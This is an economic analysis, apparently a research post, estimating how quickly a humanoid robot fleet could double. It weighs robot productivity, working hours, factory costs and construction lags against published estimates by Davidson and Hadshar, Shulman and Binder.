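Suppose a robot works at 80 percent of human speed, succeeds 95 percent of the time and needs three minutes of help an hour. The bracket is then 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.71. At Davidson and Hadshar's $20 an hour and 6,000 hours a year, the robot produces about $85,000 of work a year and takes 14 months to earn back a price of $100,000, compared with 5 months in their estimate. About five of the nine extra months come from dropping their assumption that robots are twice as productive as average workers. The other four come from the robot's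 slower speed, occasional failures and need for help.

### Measuring the factors

The wage should be the full cost of employing whoever does the job now, including payroll taxes and benefits. That cost is only an upper limit on the value of the robot's work if a simpler machine could do the same job. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes Ben Armstrong, director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, as saying that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". A humanoid that carries boxes where a conveyor belt would do is worth only what the conveyor costs. Wages may also fall as robots multiply.

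Hours should be an average over every robot the owner has bought, including those that are charging or in the repair shop.

Speed and success are hard to measure separately, because a robot that gets more time succeeds more often. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, deals with this by timing each success. He tested four AI models on one robot arm, which moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The person running the tests did not know which model was controlling the arm. For comparison, a person steered the same arm remotely, so its mechanical limits affected both the models and the human operator.

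The score is the human's average time per item divided by the model's, with an item lost for good counted as taking four minutes. The best model scored 13.8 percent, so by this measure it took about seven times as long as the person. The score already includes failures, so multiplying it by a success rate would count them twice.

Arkhangelskiy trained all four models on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations, with default settings, so a company that tuned one model for one job could probably do much better. But a person using their own hands would probably beat a person steering an arm, so the score may understate the gap between the models and an ordinary worker.

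The cost of a failure depends on the job. A robot that fumbles a piece of cloth can try again, but one that drops a part into a welding machine may stop a whole line, and the damage has to be subtracted from the value of the robot's output. Small failure rates also compound over a sequence of steps. A robot that succeeds at 97 percent of steps gets through ten in a row only 74 percent of the time.

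Supervision includes the time people spend watching, resetting and clearing up after the robot. The formula subtracts it because a helper costs the same however little the robot produces. If one person looks after ten robots, the helper's wage equals 5 percent of the value of the robots' output when they work twice as fast as people, but a third when they work at 30 percent of human speed.

### Working through the night

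Binder assumes a robot works all 8,760 hours of the year, about 4.4 times a human working year. Davidson and Hadshar use a factor of 3 instead, which leaves about seven and a half hours a day for charging, repairs and waiting.

A robot need not stop working for long to recharge. *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* (Price, 2025) describes a humanoid that changes its own battery in under three minutes. If each battery lasted two hours, the changes would take about 2 percent of the robot's time, though the owner would have to buy spare batteries.

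Robots that stop to recharge need other robots to take over. In May 2026 the American company Figure livestreamed three of its Figure 03 humanoids sorting parcels around the clock. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports the company's total of roughly 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. A single Figure 03 takes about 2.8 seconds per parcel, so only one robot seems to have been sorting at a time.

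The workstation therefore ran for 24 hours a day, but each robot averaged only eight hours a day, or about 2,900 hours a year. Figure might have managed with two robots, each working almost 4,400 hours a year. Assuming from the stream that each robot worked 8,760 hours a year would have overstated its output by a factor of two or three.

There is little evidence on repairs. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports few hardware failures, mostly in the forearm, during a pilot with the company's previous model. But the pilot lasted only about 1,250 operating hours, which a robot on Davidson and Hadshar's schedule would reach in two and a half months.

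How many hours a robot can work depends more on the rest of the factory than on its battery. A robot that loads a welding machine can work at night only if the machine is running and a person or another robot brings the parts. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which is at most 2,600 hours a year per robot, or 1.3 times a human working year. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two robots took part, so the 1,250 hours come to about 625 each over 11 months.

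A plant that already runs three shifts can use a robot in all of them. In a plant with one shift, the extra hours are worth nothing until the owner automates the rest of the line or hires people to run it at night. The doubling estimates assume a fully automated economy, where every machine can run at night, so a factor of 3 seems reasonable. A factor of 4.4 leaves no time for repairs. For the first robots sold to ordinary factories, a factor between 1.3 and 2 would be safer.

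### Twice as productive as an average worker

Davidson and Hadshar take their factor of 2 from research on differences between workers. They cite a study in which workers one standard deviation above the median produced twice as much as the median worker, measured in dollars. Workers two standard deviations above the median produced 7 times as much, and those three above produced 25 times as much. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one worker in six is at least one standard deviation above the median, and about one in 740 is at least three above. These results can hardly describe manual work, because they would mean that about one labourer in 740 could unload at least 25 lorries in the time a typical colleague unloads one.

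In the same paper, Davidson and Hadshar cite two studies that fit the question better. In one, which they describe as covering mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average. They calculate that a worker three standard deviations above average would produce 1.6 times the average based on that study, and 1.9 times based on the other.

| Robot's productivity relative to an average worker | Annual output value | Payback time of a $100,000 robot |
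|---|---|---|
| 2 (the published assumption) | $240,000 | 5 months |
| 1.6 to 1.9 (the best worker in about 740) | $192,000 to $228,000 | 5.3 to 6.3 months |
| 1.2 (one standard deviation above average) | $144,000 | 8.3 months |

So a factor of 2 is too high for manual work, but the error is small if robots match the very best workers. Whether they could depends on why some people produce more than others. Software could supply concentration, planning and good technique, and a company could copy the best technique to every robot overnight. But software could not make a robot's motors faster or its grip more secure, and a robot that works near people may have to move slowly for safety.

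In many jobs, the worker also does not set the pace. At BMW, the robots had 84 seconds for each cycle, including 37 to load parts after the welding machine's door opened. If the other 47 seconds depend on the welding machine, a robot that loads twice as fast would shorten the cycle to 65.5 seconds and raise output by 28 percent, but only if the rest of the line can speed up too.

This factor is also in some tension with the rest of the paper. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to coach human workers first, bringing most of them close to the level of the best. If pay stayed the same, human work would then cost less per finished item, and a robot as good as the best workers would be worth little more than an ordinary worker's pay for the same hours. They point out that pay for manual work might rise, which would offset this.

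### Performance in factories and warehouses

Most of the figures on humanoid robots at work in 2025 and 2026 come from companies that make or use them. At BMW, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, three in each cycle, so they completed about 30,000 cycles. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, this would have taken about 700 hours. It took 1,250, so the robots averaged about 56 percent of the required pace. Some of the extra time may be due to production line stoppages unrelated to the robots. Figure gives its targets for accuracy (above 99 percent per shift) and human interventions (none), but not the robots' actual results.

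BMW has since moved on to Figure 03, which collects parts and puts them in order for the assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. Carscoops reports that Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice-president for logistics at the plant, told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots were still slower than people. He didn't say how much slower, but his statement carries some weight because BMW is the customer.

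Robots have done better at sorting parcels. ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) covers a ten-hour contest at Figure in which an intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robot side 12,732, or 98.5 percent as many. The ten hours included the intern's breaks. If he rested for an hour, he took about 2.5 seconds per parcel while working, and the robot's speed was 89 percent of his. The 98.5 percent figure already includes the robot's gain from working through the breaks, so an estimate that uses it should not add that gain again.

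Figure may also define failure narrowly. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures in the first eight hours of the livestream, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. But a reporter who watched part of it noticed a couple of wrongly sorted parcels (TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*), so Adcock was presumably counting only stoppages.

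Chinese manufacturers have published lower productivity figures for some jobs and higher ones for others. In The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the company's latest humanoid is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so this estimate is probably not too low. The company hopes to reach 80 percent by 2027.

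A robot can have a high success rate and still have very low output. Aitu, which makes sewing equipment, says its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time (People's Daily Online, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). But its chief executive puts their efficiency at only 20 to 30 percent of a person's (羊城晚报, *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？*, 2026). At a trade fair, one of them took ten seconds just to move a piece of cloth onto a table.

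| Robot and task | Output relative to a person | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | 56% of the line's required pace | Calculated from Figure's totals |
| Figure 03, sorting parcels | 98.5% over ten hours | Figure's own contest |
| UBTech Walker S2, stacking boxes and quality control | 30–50% | UBTech |
| Aitu prototype, handling fabric | 20–30% | Aitu |
| PIABOT G2, cutting threads in seat-belt parts | up to 140% | People's Daily Online |
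| Four AI models on a robot arm, moving items between bins | 6–14% | Arkhangelskiy |

The 140 percent figure comes from comparing a worker's usual time of 18 seconds with the robot's best time of 12.9 seconds, so the robot's average speed must be less than 140 percent of the worker's. PIABOT also reports that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A robot that averages three errors per shift would still complete about one shift in twenty without any, so a single perfect shift does not rule out an error every few hours.

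Only Arkhangelskiy's figures come from a blinded test by someone who did not make the models. They are also the lowest, partly because he did not tune the models for the job. The best results in the table come from robots that repeat one task at one workstation, and small changes can undo that performance. When Arkhangelskiy moved a camera and a bin to the opposite side, one model's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* calls reliability and safety the biggest remaining bottleneck, and warns that impressive skills may work less well with a different table and different lighting.

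Ordinary commercial use may also be rarer than the announcements suggest. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, told the Financial Times that many deployments were still demonstrations or proofs of concept, and that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres.

### Slow robots and missing tasks

A slow robot and a robot that cannot do certain tasks both earn less, so they can look alike in a payback calculation, but they affect doubling very differently. If robots do every task at half human speed, a robot factory needs twice as many robots as it would at full human speed, and the fleet grows more slowly but still without human workers.

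Suppose instead that making a robot takes twenty tasks of equal length, and robots do nineteen of them, or 95 percent of the work, at full speed. The factory still cannot finish any robots without people to do the last task, however fast the robots are. Production can grow until all the workers available for that task are busy, and after that adding more robots does not increase it.

Robots in today's factories do far less than that. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that they perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. UBTech's robots need a person to change their hands between tasks.

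Binder estimates that production could grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This assumes that everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks moves to the last one. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the last task by then.

The figure is very sensitive to how many workers can move to the missing task. Out of every 100 workers, 5 already do that task and robots free the other 95. If only a quarter of those 95 can do it, the number of workers on the task rises from 5 to about 29, which allows less than a sixfold increase.

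| Share of freed workers who can do the missing task | Possible growth in production |
|---|---|
| None | none |
| 10% | 2.9-fold |
| 25% | 5.8-fold |
| 50% | 10.5-fold |
| All | 20-fold |

The tasks that robots learn last may well be hard for people to learn too. 羊城晚报 gives the example of experienced chemical plant workers who can tell from a machine's vibration or noise what is happening inside it. If such skills take years to acquire, few freed workers could learn them in time, and the results in the lower rows of the table could not be achieved. If robots instead lack skills such as feeling for a loose cable or picking up slippery cloth, most people could do the work after a short training, and Binder's figure would be roughly right.

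His argument also depends on how long the missing task takes. One task in twenty might need a fifth of all the working hours, and production could then grow only fivefold even if every worker moved to that task. The work may also come in small pieces. If every workstation needs a person for three minutes an hour, one person can cover twenty workstations only if the workstations are close together and never need help at the same time.

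The small size of the robot industry favours Binder, because the industry could hire people from the whole economy, including many whom robots had not replaced. Robot production could then grow by much more than twentyfold before it ran out of workers, although production in the economy as a whole could not. A few tasks that robots could not do would probably not prevent the early doublings, provided that people could learn them quickly. Those tasks would matter more later, when the robot industry had become a large part of the economy.

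### The break-even point

Even robots that can do every task might produce too little to keep their numbers up. Each year a robot has to cover its running costs and its share of the cost of a replacement:

annual output value > price / working life + yearly running costs

The price here should be the unit cost plus installation. The table uses Todd's running costs, which are a third of the price each year plus $1.14 an hour. A robot that matches a human worker would produce $120,000 a year at the pay and hours Davidson and Hadshar use. The break-even pace is the value of speed times success, minus supervision (the bracket in the first formula), at which the fleet can just replace itself.

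| Robot | Replacement per year | Running costs per year | Break-even pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, lasts three years | $33,300 | $40,200 | 61% of a person's |
| $100,000, lasts one year | $100,000 | $40,200 | 117% |
| $30,000, lasts three years | $10,000 | $16,800 | 22% |
| $30,000, lasts one year | $30,000 | $16,800 | 39% |

If one person looks after every ten robots, the robots must work ten percentage points faster to break even.

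UBTech's robots may be close to breaking even. With an estimated unit cost of about $68,000 and a three-year life, the break-even pace is 43 percent, within Tam's range of 30 to 50 percent. But this calculation assumes long hours and American pay, and the lower pay in Chinese factories would raise the break-even pace. It also ignores installation, human help and the many tasks the robots cannot do.

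Just above the break-even point, a small difference in pace greatly changes the doubling time. If owners reinvest everything in $100,000 robots that last three years, the growth formula gives a doubling time of 5 months at twice human pace, 18 months at human pace, 3 years at 80 percent and 6.6 years at 70 percent. Halving the pace from 200 to 100 percent of human pace more than triples the doubling time, because running costs and replacements stay the same while output falls.

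## Adding the cost and building time of factories

A robot's price includes only a small payment towards the factory that made it. Suppose a factory costs $2 billion, makes 10,000 robots a year and lasts ten years. It makes 100,000 robots in that time, so its owners can recover the $2 billion by adding $20,000 to the price of each one. Accountants call this amortisation, which means spreading the factory's cost over its years of use.

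If the fleet doubles every year, its owners cannot spread the factory's cost over as many robots. To add 10,000 robots to a fleet of 10,000 within a year, they need that $2 billion factory at the start and must recover its cost from that year's output alone. Each robot then carries $200,000 of factory cost instead of $20,000. If its other costs come to $80,000, the $100,000 robot now costs $280,000. The owners can still use the factory the following year, but the fleet must then grow by 20,000 robots, so they have to add more capacity.

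### Two published corrections

Shulman told Patel that a company might now use a factory for ten years and its equipment for five, spreading the purchase price over those years of production. He reasoned that if the whole industrial system had to double in a year, capital costs could rise about tenfold. That figure fits the longest-lived assets, such as large buildings. By the same reasoning, capital costs for equipment that lasts five years would rise only fivefold.

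He weighed this against cost reductions of tenfold or more and concluded that the robot fleet would double in less than a year, and in significantly less time as the process went on.

The first part of that conclusion holds without such large savings. If factories account for a fifth of the price of Shulman's $50,000 robot, a tenfold rise in their cost brings the price to $140,000. A robot that produced $210,000 a year, the output of an ordinary worker who never stopped, would still pay for itself within a year unless factories made up more than about 36 percent of the original price. Shulman needs the savings for his further claim that doubling times could fall to months.

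Davidson and Hadshar start from their 5-month payback time and lengthen it because new factories cost money and building them quickly costs more. A factory that normally takes one to two years to build would be far more expensive to build in weeks. They judge that both problems become minor at a doubling time of around two years, which gives them a range of one to two years. They then lower the estimate to about one year or less to account for savings on human thinking work.

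### The correction as an equation

The equation below for the correction follows from both sources' reasoning, but neither source writes it out. The equation and the results calculated from it are therefore not published estimates.

Let c be today's price of a robot, v the value of its work in a year, k the share of the price that pays for factories, and L the number of years over which their owners spread the cost. Enough factory capital to make one robot a year then costs k·c·L. If the owners must recover that money within T years, the factory makes T robots in that time, and each robot carries k·c·L/T. The robot's work over T years has to cover this and all its other costs:

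v·T = (1 − k)·c + k·c·L/T

With v = $240,000, c = $100,000, k = 0.2 and L = 10, T is about 1.1 years, or 13 months, compared with 5 months in the simple calculation.

T is still a payback time, so with continuous reinvestment the doubling time is ln 2 times T, or about 9 months. If a third of the fleet wears out each year, the doubling time rises to more than 11 months. The same losses added only two weeks to the simple estimate. They add more here because the fleet grows more slowly and the replacements also need factory space.

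The least certain input is k. We can't estimate it from Unitree's accounts, because the company's suppliers own most of the machine tools. As a rough check, Davidson and Hadshar's figures for US manufacturing come to $2.08 of physical capital for each dollar of yearly output. At that ratio, the whole chain of factories behind a $100,000 robot would need about $208,000 of capital for each robot it makes in a year. The values chosen above for k and L imply $200,000.

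Ten years also looks reasonable for L. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which calculates growth rates from US industrial statistics, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Structures make up about half of the capital in its model, so the average loss is around 9 percent a year, which implies a life of about 11 years. An error in L matters little if k is wrong in the opposite direction, because a 10 percent share spread over 20 years gives almost the same T as a 20 percent share spread over ten.

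| Share of the price that pays for factories | Factory capital per robot made in a year | Payback time | Doubling time, continuous reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 5% | $50,000 | 8.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 10% | $100,000 | 10.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 20% | $200,000 | 13.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 50% | $500,000 | 18.6 months | 12.9 months |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 24.5 months | 17.0 months |

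Even a small factory share makes a large difference. At 5 percent, the payback time is already two-thirds longer than the simple estimate.

Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years corresponds to factory shares of 16 to 95 percent. They say output rises sixfold over two years, when the correct figure is 4.8-fold, but this error matters little because the upper end of their range is an extreme case.

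Counting only the final assembly plant makes k too small. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) gives an investment of $200 million for a plant that can make 10,000 Megapacks (large batteries for electricity grids) a year, or only $20,000 of capital per unit of yearly production. A robot plant with the same ratio would appear to have a payback time of under 7 months, but only because the calculation leaves out the factories that make the parts.

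### Why better robots help less

In the simple calculation, a robot that produces twice as much pays for itself in half the time. In the corrected one, the factory cost per robot depends on T. If the fleet is to double twice as fast, each factory has half as long to pay for itself, and every robot carries twice as much of its cost. When factories dominate the total, the other costs drop out of the equation and leave

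T ≈ √(k·L·c/v)

The payback time then varies with the square root of c/v, so doubling a robot's output shortens it by 29 percent instead of 50. With the values used here, factories account for most but not all of the cost, so the actual reduction is between 29 and 50 percent.

| Robot | Simple payback time | Payback time with new factories |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, produces $240,000 a year | 5.0 months | 13.1 months |
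| $100,000, produces $480,000 a year | 2.5 months | 8.8 months |
| $100,000, produces $120,000 a year (human-equal) | 10.0 months | 20.0 months |
| $30,000, produces $240,000 a year | 1.5 months | 6.6 months |
| $30,000, produces $262,800 a year (Binder's figures) | 1.4 months | 6.3 months |

The square root also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in its inputs. If robots are half as productive as Davidson and Hadshar assume, the simple payback time doubles, but the corrected one rises by about half. The gap between their figures and Binder's shrinks from a factor of almost four to two.

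This assumes that factories account for a fifth of the cheap robot's price too. If a manufacturer gets the price down to $30,000 by replacing manual assembly with expensive machinery, the factory share will be higher and the improvement smaller.

Savings on human thinking work also shorten the doubling time less than Davidson and Hadshar estimate. They halve the doubling time when the cost halves, but in the equation, halving the cost of both robots and factories reduces T by a third, from 13.1 months to 8.8. If AI saves the same $50,000 per robot but factories cost as much as before, T falls only to 11.7 months. Halving all costs would reduce their range of one to two years to roughly 8 to 17 months, rather than 6 to 12. That still supports "about one year", but makes "or less" more doubtful.

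### The delay before a factory produces anything

The calculation so far leaves out the construction lag, the time between committing resources to a factory or machine and getting output from it. During that time, the money invested earns nothing.

The effect is easiest to see with a single kind of capital. Let a be the yearly growth rate without any delay, and τ the lag in years. The robots that start work today are the ones that the fleet paid for τ years ago, when it was smaller. If the fleet grows at rate g, its size then was e^(−gτ) times its size now, so

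g = a·e^(−gτ)

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by guessing a value and correcting it until the two sides agree. With a = 2.4 a year and a lag of six months, g is about 1.27 a year, and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to about 6.5. As a check, a fleet of 100 robots that doubles every 6.5 months had about 53 robots six months ago. Those 53 earned enough to buy robots at a rate of 127 a year, which for a fleet of 100 is a growth rate of 1.27.

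When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, g stays close to a, and growth depends mostly on what robots earn. When the lag is long, growth depends mostly on building time. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) finds the same two cases for industries in general. Reinvestment determines the growth rate where plants are quick to build, as in electronics, while construction time determines it for power plants and other infrastructure.

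With a lag of one year, for example, the simple robot fleet doubles in 8.9 months. Doubling every robot's output would cut this to 6.4 months, and halving the lag would cut it to 6.5, so the two improvements have about the same effect.

The result changes little if some factories take longer to build than others. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), some investment comes into use quickly and some slowly. If the average delay equals the time capital needs to produce its own value, growth falls to roughly 60 percent of its rate without delay, compared with 57 percent for a fixed delay of the same length.

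A delay also makes early growth uneven. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, analysed an economy in which output is proportional to capital and new capital takes time to build. The economy has one steady growth path but oscillates as it approaches that path. A wave of factory starts would produce a wave of completions later, with little growth in between. A doubling time measured from a few months of robot fleet data could therefore be far from the long-run one.

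Long building times do not strictly rule out fast doubling, because owners can start building the factories for later doublings before they need them. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a 5-month doubling time would require factories to be built in weeks, a 50-fold speedup. The lag equation gives a looser limit. With a six-month lag, the fleet could double every 5 months if each robot earned its price 3.8 times a year instead of 2.4. With a one-year lag, each robot would have to earn its price almost nine times a year. Slow construction therefore prevents such growth mainly by making it too expensive.

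### Combining the cost and the delay

The lag should be shorter than the building time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates it at about half, because builders commit money and materials gradually. On a six-month project, they lay the foundations six months before the factory starts production but install the last machines just before it does.

The one-sector equation also delays all spending equally, even though most of the spending on a robot itself involves no such delay. Delaying only the spending on factories is more realistic, and it multiplies the factory cost in the earlier equation by e^(gτ). The last column of the table uses this method for a $100,000 robot with a 20 percent factory share, continuous reinvestment and no losses.

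| Time to build a factory | Average lag | Doubling time, lag only | Doubling time, factory cost and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5.2 months | 9.9 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 6.5 months | 10.7 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 8.9 months | 12.2 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 12.8 months | 14.8 months |

A six-month lag adds three months to the simple estimate but less than two months once the estimate includes the cost of factories. This is because the cost of factories already slows growth, and a lag delays a slower-growing fleet less. Adding the two corrections separately would therefore overstate the delay.

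### How long factories take to build

Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the fastest that builders in China could manage if demand were enormous and money unlimited. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and most Western countries need two years or more. Besides putting up the building, the owners have to install and test precision machines, develop the production process and train people to run it.

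The best-known record is for Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* gives 168 working days from permits to a finished plant. *The AI Industrial Explosion* omits the word "working" and treats the 168 days as about six months. But at five working days a week, 168 working days is nearly eight months, which matches Denain and Rivière's figure for the time from groundbreaking to trial production. The city government's figures imply that it took a full year for the plant to officially go into operation.

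| Project | Building time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | 8 months | Groundbreaking to trial production |
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | 12 months | Groundbreaking to official operation |
| Tesla battery plant, Shanghai | 9 months | Groundbreaking to official operation |
| New plants of listed companies | About 2 years on average | Construction lead time |
| Large projects in India | 2.5 years (median) | Announcement to completion |

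The figure for listed companies comes from *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000), which drew on newspapers and trade journals. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) covers almost 43,000 completed projects in India. Its median overstates the time to build a factory because it includes planning time and projects such as railways, canals and housing. Manufacturing projects were among the quicker ones. Still, a tenth of all projects took ten years or more, and one late supplier can delay many robot factories.

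Very large plants may not take much longer to build than ordinary ones. In India, a project that cost 1 percent more took 0.18 percent longer, so one that cost ten times as much would take about 50 percent longer. Koeva Brooks found that size generally made no difference to building time.

Even a determined company can fall well behind the Shanghai record, as Tesla has with its robot factory in Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026. Nearly six months later, builders had put up most of the steel frame and were pouring concrete for several floors, according to Zhou (2026) in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. After the same length of time, the Shanghai car plant was about two months from trial production.

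Tesla plans an eventual capacity of 10 million robots a year for the Texas site. Denain and Rivière's floor-space estimate suggests this would take around 110 million square feet, about 20 times the size of Tesla's existing Texas factory. The site would therefore need to produce far more per square foot than car plants or today's humanoid factories do.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Manufacturers can make the first robots without entirely new factories by converting car plants and other existing ones. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla had started making humanoids at Fremont by late October, while its Texas factory was still under construction. As long as suitable plants remain, the cost of new ones has little effect on growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to have improved a lot by the time manufacturers run out of plants to convert,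 which would make new factories cheaper.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts outside investment, which could also pay for factories before robots have earned the money. But this investment cannot make concrete cure or machines arrive sooner.

Robots could speed up construction by working day and night. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews and better logistics might cut building times to between three and six months. But the gain over the fastest human projects may be modest, because people already work this way when speed is worth the money. Fernandes and Rigato mention the construction of the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock, and of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, where 1,000 people worked in two shifts, seven days a week.

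Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 construction workers could build enough assembly plants to produce 10 million humanoids a year. Supplier factories would need more workers, but robots would not be filling a large shortage of builders at first. Their early advantage over human builders would mostly be that they can work longer hours.

Building faster also costs more. The Pentagon was budgeted at $35 million and ended up costing $63 million, 80 percent more, though haste may not explain all of the overrun. In the combined calculation, cutting a factory's building time from two years to six months would shorten the doubling time from 12.2 months to 9.9 if it added nothing to the cost. If it made the factory 80 percent more expensive, the fleet would double in 12.5 months, slightly more slowly than with the two-year factory. Building faster shortens the doubling time only if it adds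 less than about 67 percent to the factory's cost.

How much companies would pay to build faster depends on what the delay costs them. Fernandes and Rigato studied Indian firms whose banks had to cut lending after 2015, which made those firms value money now more than money later. The more exposed firms started fewer projects but finished existing projects sooner. Building times are therefore partly a choice, and owners who could earn back a robot's price in months would have a much stronger reason to hurry than these firms had.

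Continuous work might help more once the factory is open. If running day and night doubled a factory's output, each robot would need half as much factory capital, and the payback time would fall from 13 months to 10 even if construction were no faster. Plants that already run several shifts would gain less. Machinery that wears out with use would also need replacing sooner, which would reduce the benefit.

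All of these calculations assume that robot owners can buy as many factories as they can afford at today's prices. But the makers of machine tools, steel and cement would have to expand at the same pace, and they need factories of their own. Binder's estimate includes those industries and construction lags, and still gives a doubling time of well under two years.

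## How much the robot's price matters in a whole economy

Payback times are based on the pay of the person who would otherwise do the robot's work. That makes sense for the first robots, whose owners compete with people who charge, say, $30 an hour. Once there are many millions of robots, their owners compete with one another, and customers don't need to pay more than the cost of putting another robot on the job. Binder estimates that in a fully automated economy, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. If a $30,000 robot's earnings fell to 8 percent of $30 an hour, it would earn $2.40 an hour, or about $21,000 a year, and its payback time would rise from six weeks to 17 months.

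The robot in this example works as well as before. Its price would probably fall too, since much of it pays the wages of people who make the parts. The payback time in dollars could therefore be almost any length, and it no longer indicates how fast machines can make more machines.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman agreed with Patel that financial and physical returns differ. The financial return is the money an investment earns each year as a share of its cost. The physical return is the amount of new equipment that existing equipment can make in a year, as a share of the existing stock. Talking about AI chips in the same interview, Shulman said that growth can feed on itself only as long as its products can serve as the inputs it needs, and that any other input eventually becomes a bottleneck. An estimate of a robot fleet's physical return therefore has to include all the equipment needed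 to make the robots.

### A toy economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machinery (including buildings) and robots (including the computing that controls them). To produce $100 of either in a year, it needs $105 of machinery and $7 of robots. A tenth of both wears out each year, and nobody consumes anything. The numbers are invented, but close to what Binder's results imply.

The economy owns $112 worth of equipment and makes another $100 worth each year. Replacing what wears out takes $11.20 of that, which leaves $88.80 for expansion. Dividing $88.80 by $112 gives a growth rate of 79 percent a year, and a doubling time of 10.5 months with continuous reinvestment.

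The economy can grow this fast only if robots make up one-sixteenth of its output and machines the rest. A larger share of robots would leave some of them without machines to work with, and a smaller share would leave some machines idle.

For an economy like this, with m dollars of machinery and r dollars of robots for each dollar of yearly output, and a share d of both wearing out each year, the growth rate is

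g = 1/(m + r) − d

The robot's price affects only r, which is much smaller than m. The table shows the results of raising the prices of robots and computing together, and compares them with those Binder found for the US economy with its plants running day and night.

| Robots and computing | Needed per $100 of yearly output | Growth per year, toy economy | Doubling time, toy economy | Growth per year, Binder |
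|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 0.85 | 9.8 months | 0.85 |
| $30,000 robot | $7 | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 0.79 |
| $100,000 robot | $23 | 0.68 | 12.2 months | not calculated |
| $300,000 robot | $70 | 0.47 | 17.6 months | 0.46 |

Raising the robot's price from Binder's $30,000 to Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 more than triples the payback time, but lengthens the toy economy's doubling time by only 17 percent. The effect of the robot's price alone is even smaller, because the 17 percent also reflects computing becoming more expensive in the same proportion.

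The toy economy also shows how a six-week payback and a doubling time of nearly a year can both be right. Suppose people would have earned $60 a year for the work that the $7 of robots do. The robots then earn back their price in 7/60 of a year, or six weeks. But every dollar of robots works with $15 of machinery. If the owners spent the whole $60 on more robots, they would need another $900 of machinery to use them, and the economy can make only about $94 of machinery a year. Because the machinery takes most of a year to double, the fleet cannot keep doubling every few weeks.

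### Binder's calculation

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's 2026 series of posts, does the same calculation for the US economy. It starts from the government's 2017 input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft includes aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Binder notes that Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

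The table has 398 usable industries. The calculation then takes five steps.

1. For each industry, Binder works out the materials and services it uses up to make a dollar's worth of output.
2. He adds the equipment and buildings the industry needs in order to make that output. Private industry owns about $27 trillion of these, and public roads, water systems and power companies bring the total to about $34 trillion.
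3. He works out how much of each kind of equipment wears out in a year and needs replacing.
4. He replaces the workers. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock stands in for about four full-time workers who earn $70,000 each, so every dollar of yearly pay for physical work requires about 10 cents' worth of robot. All workers, physical or not, also require about 5 cents' worth of data centre.
5. He assumes that the economy trades with nobody and reinvests everything, and solves for the maximum growth rate, the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. John von Neumann worked out the mathematics for this, so economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate.

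As an equation, the calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of all the industries. All of this output goes to three uses: Ax is used up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the industries need to grow at rate g, where Bx is the equipment they already hold. In the whole system, only one mix of industries lets every industry produce something and grow at the same rate, and that rate is the maximum.

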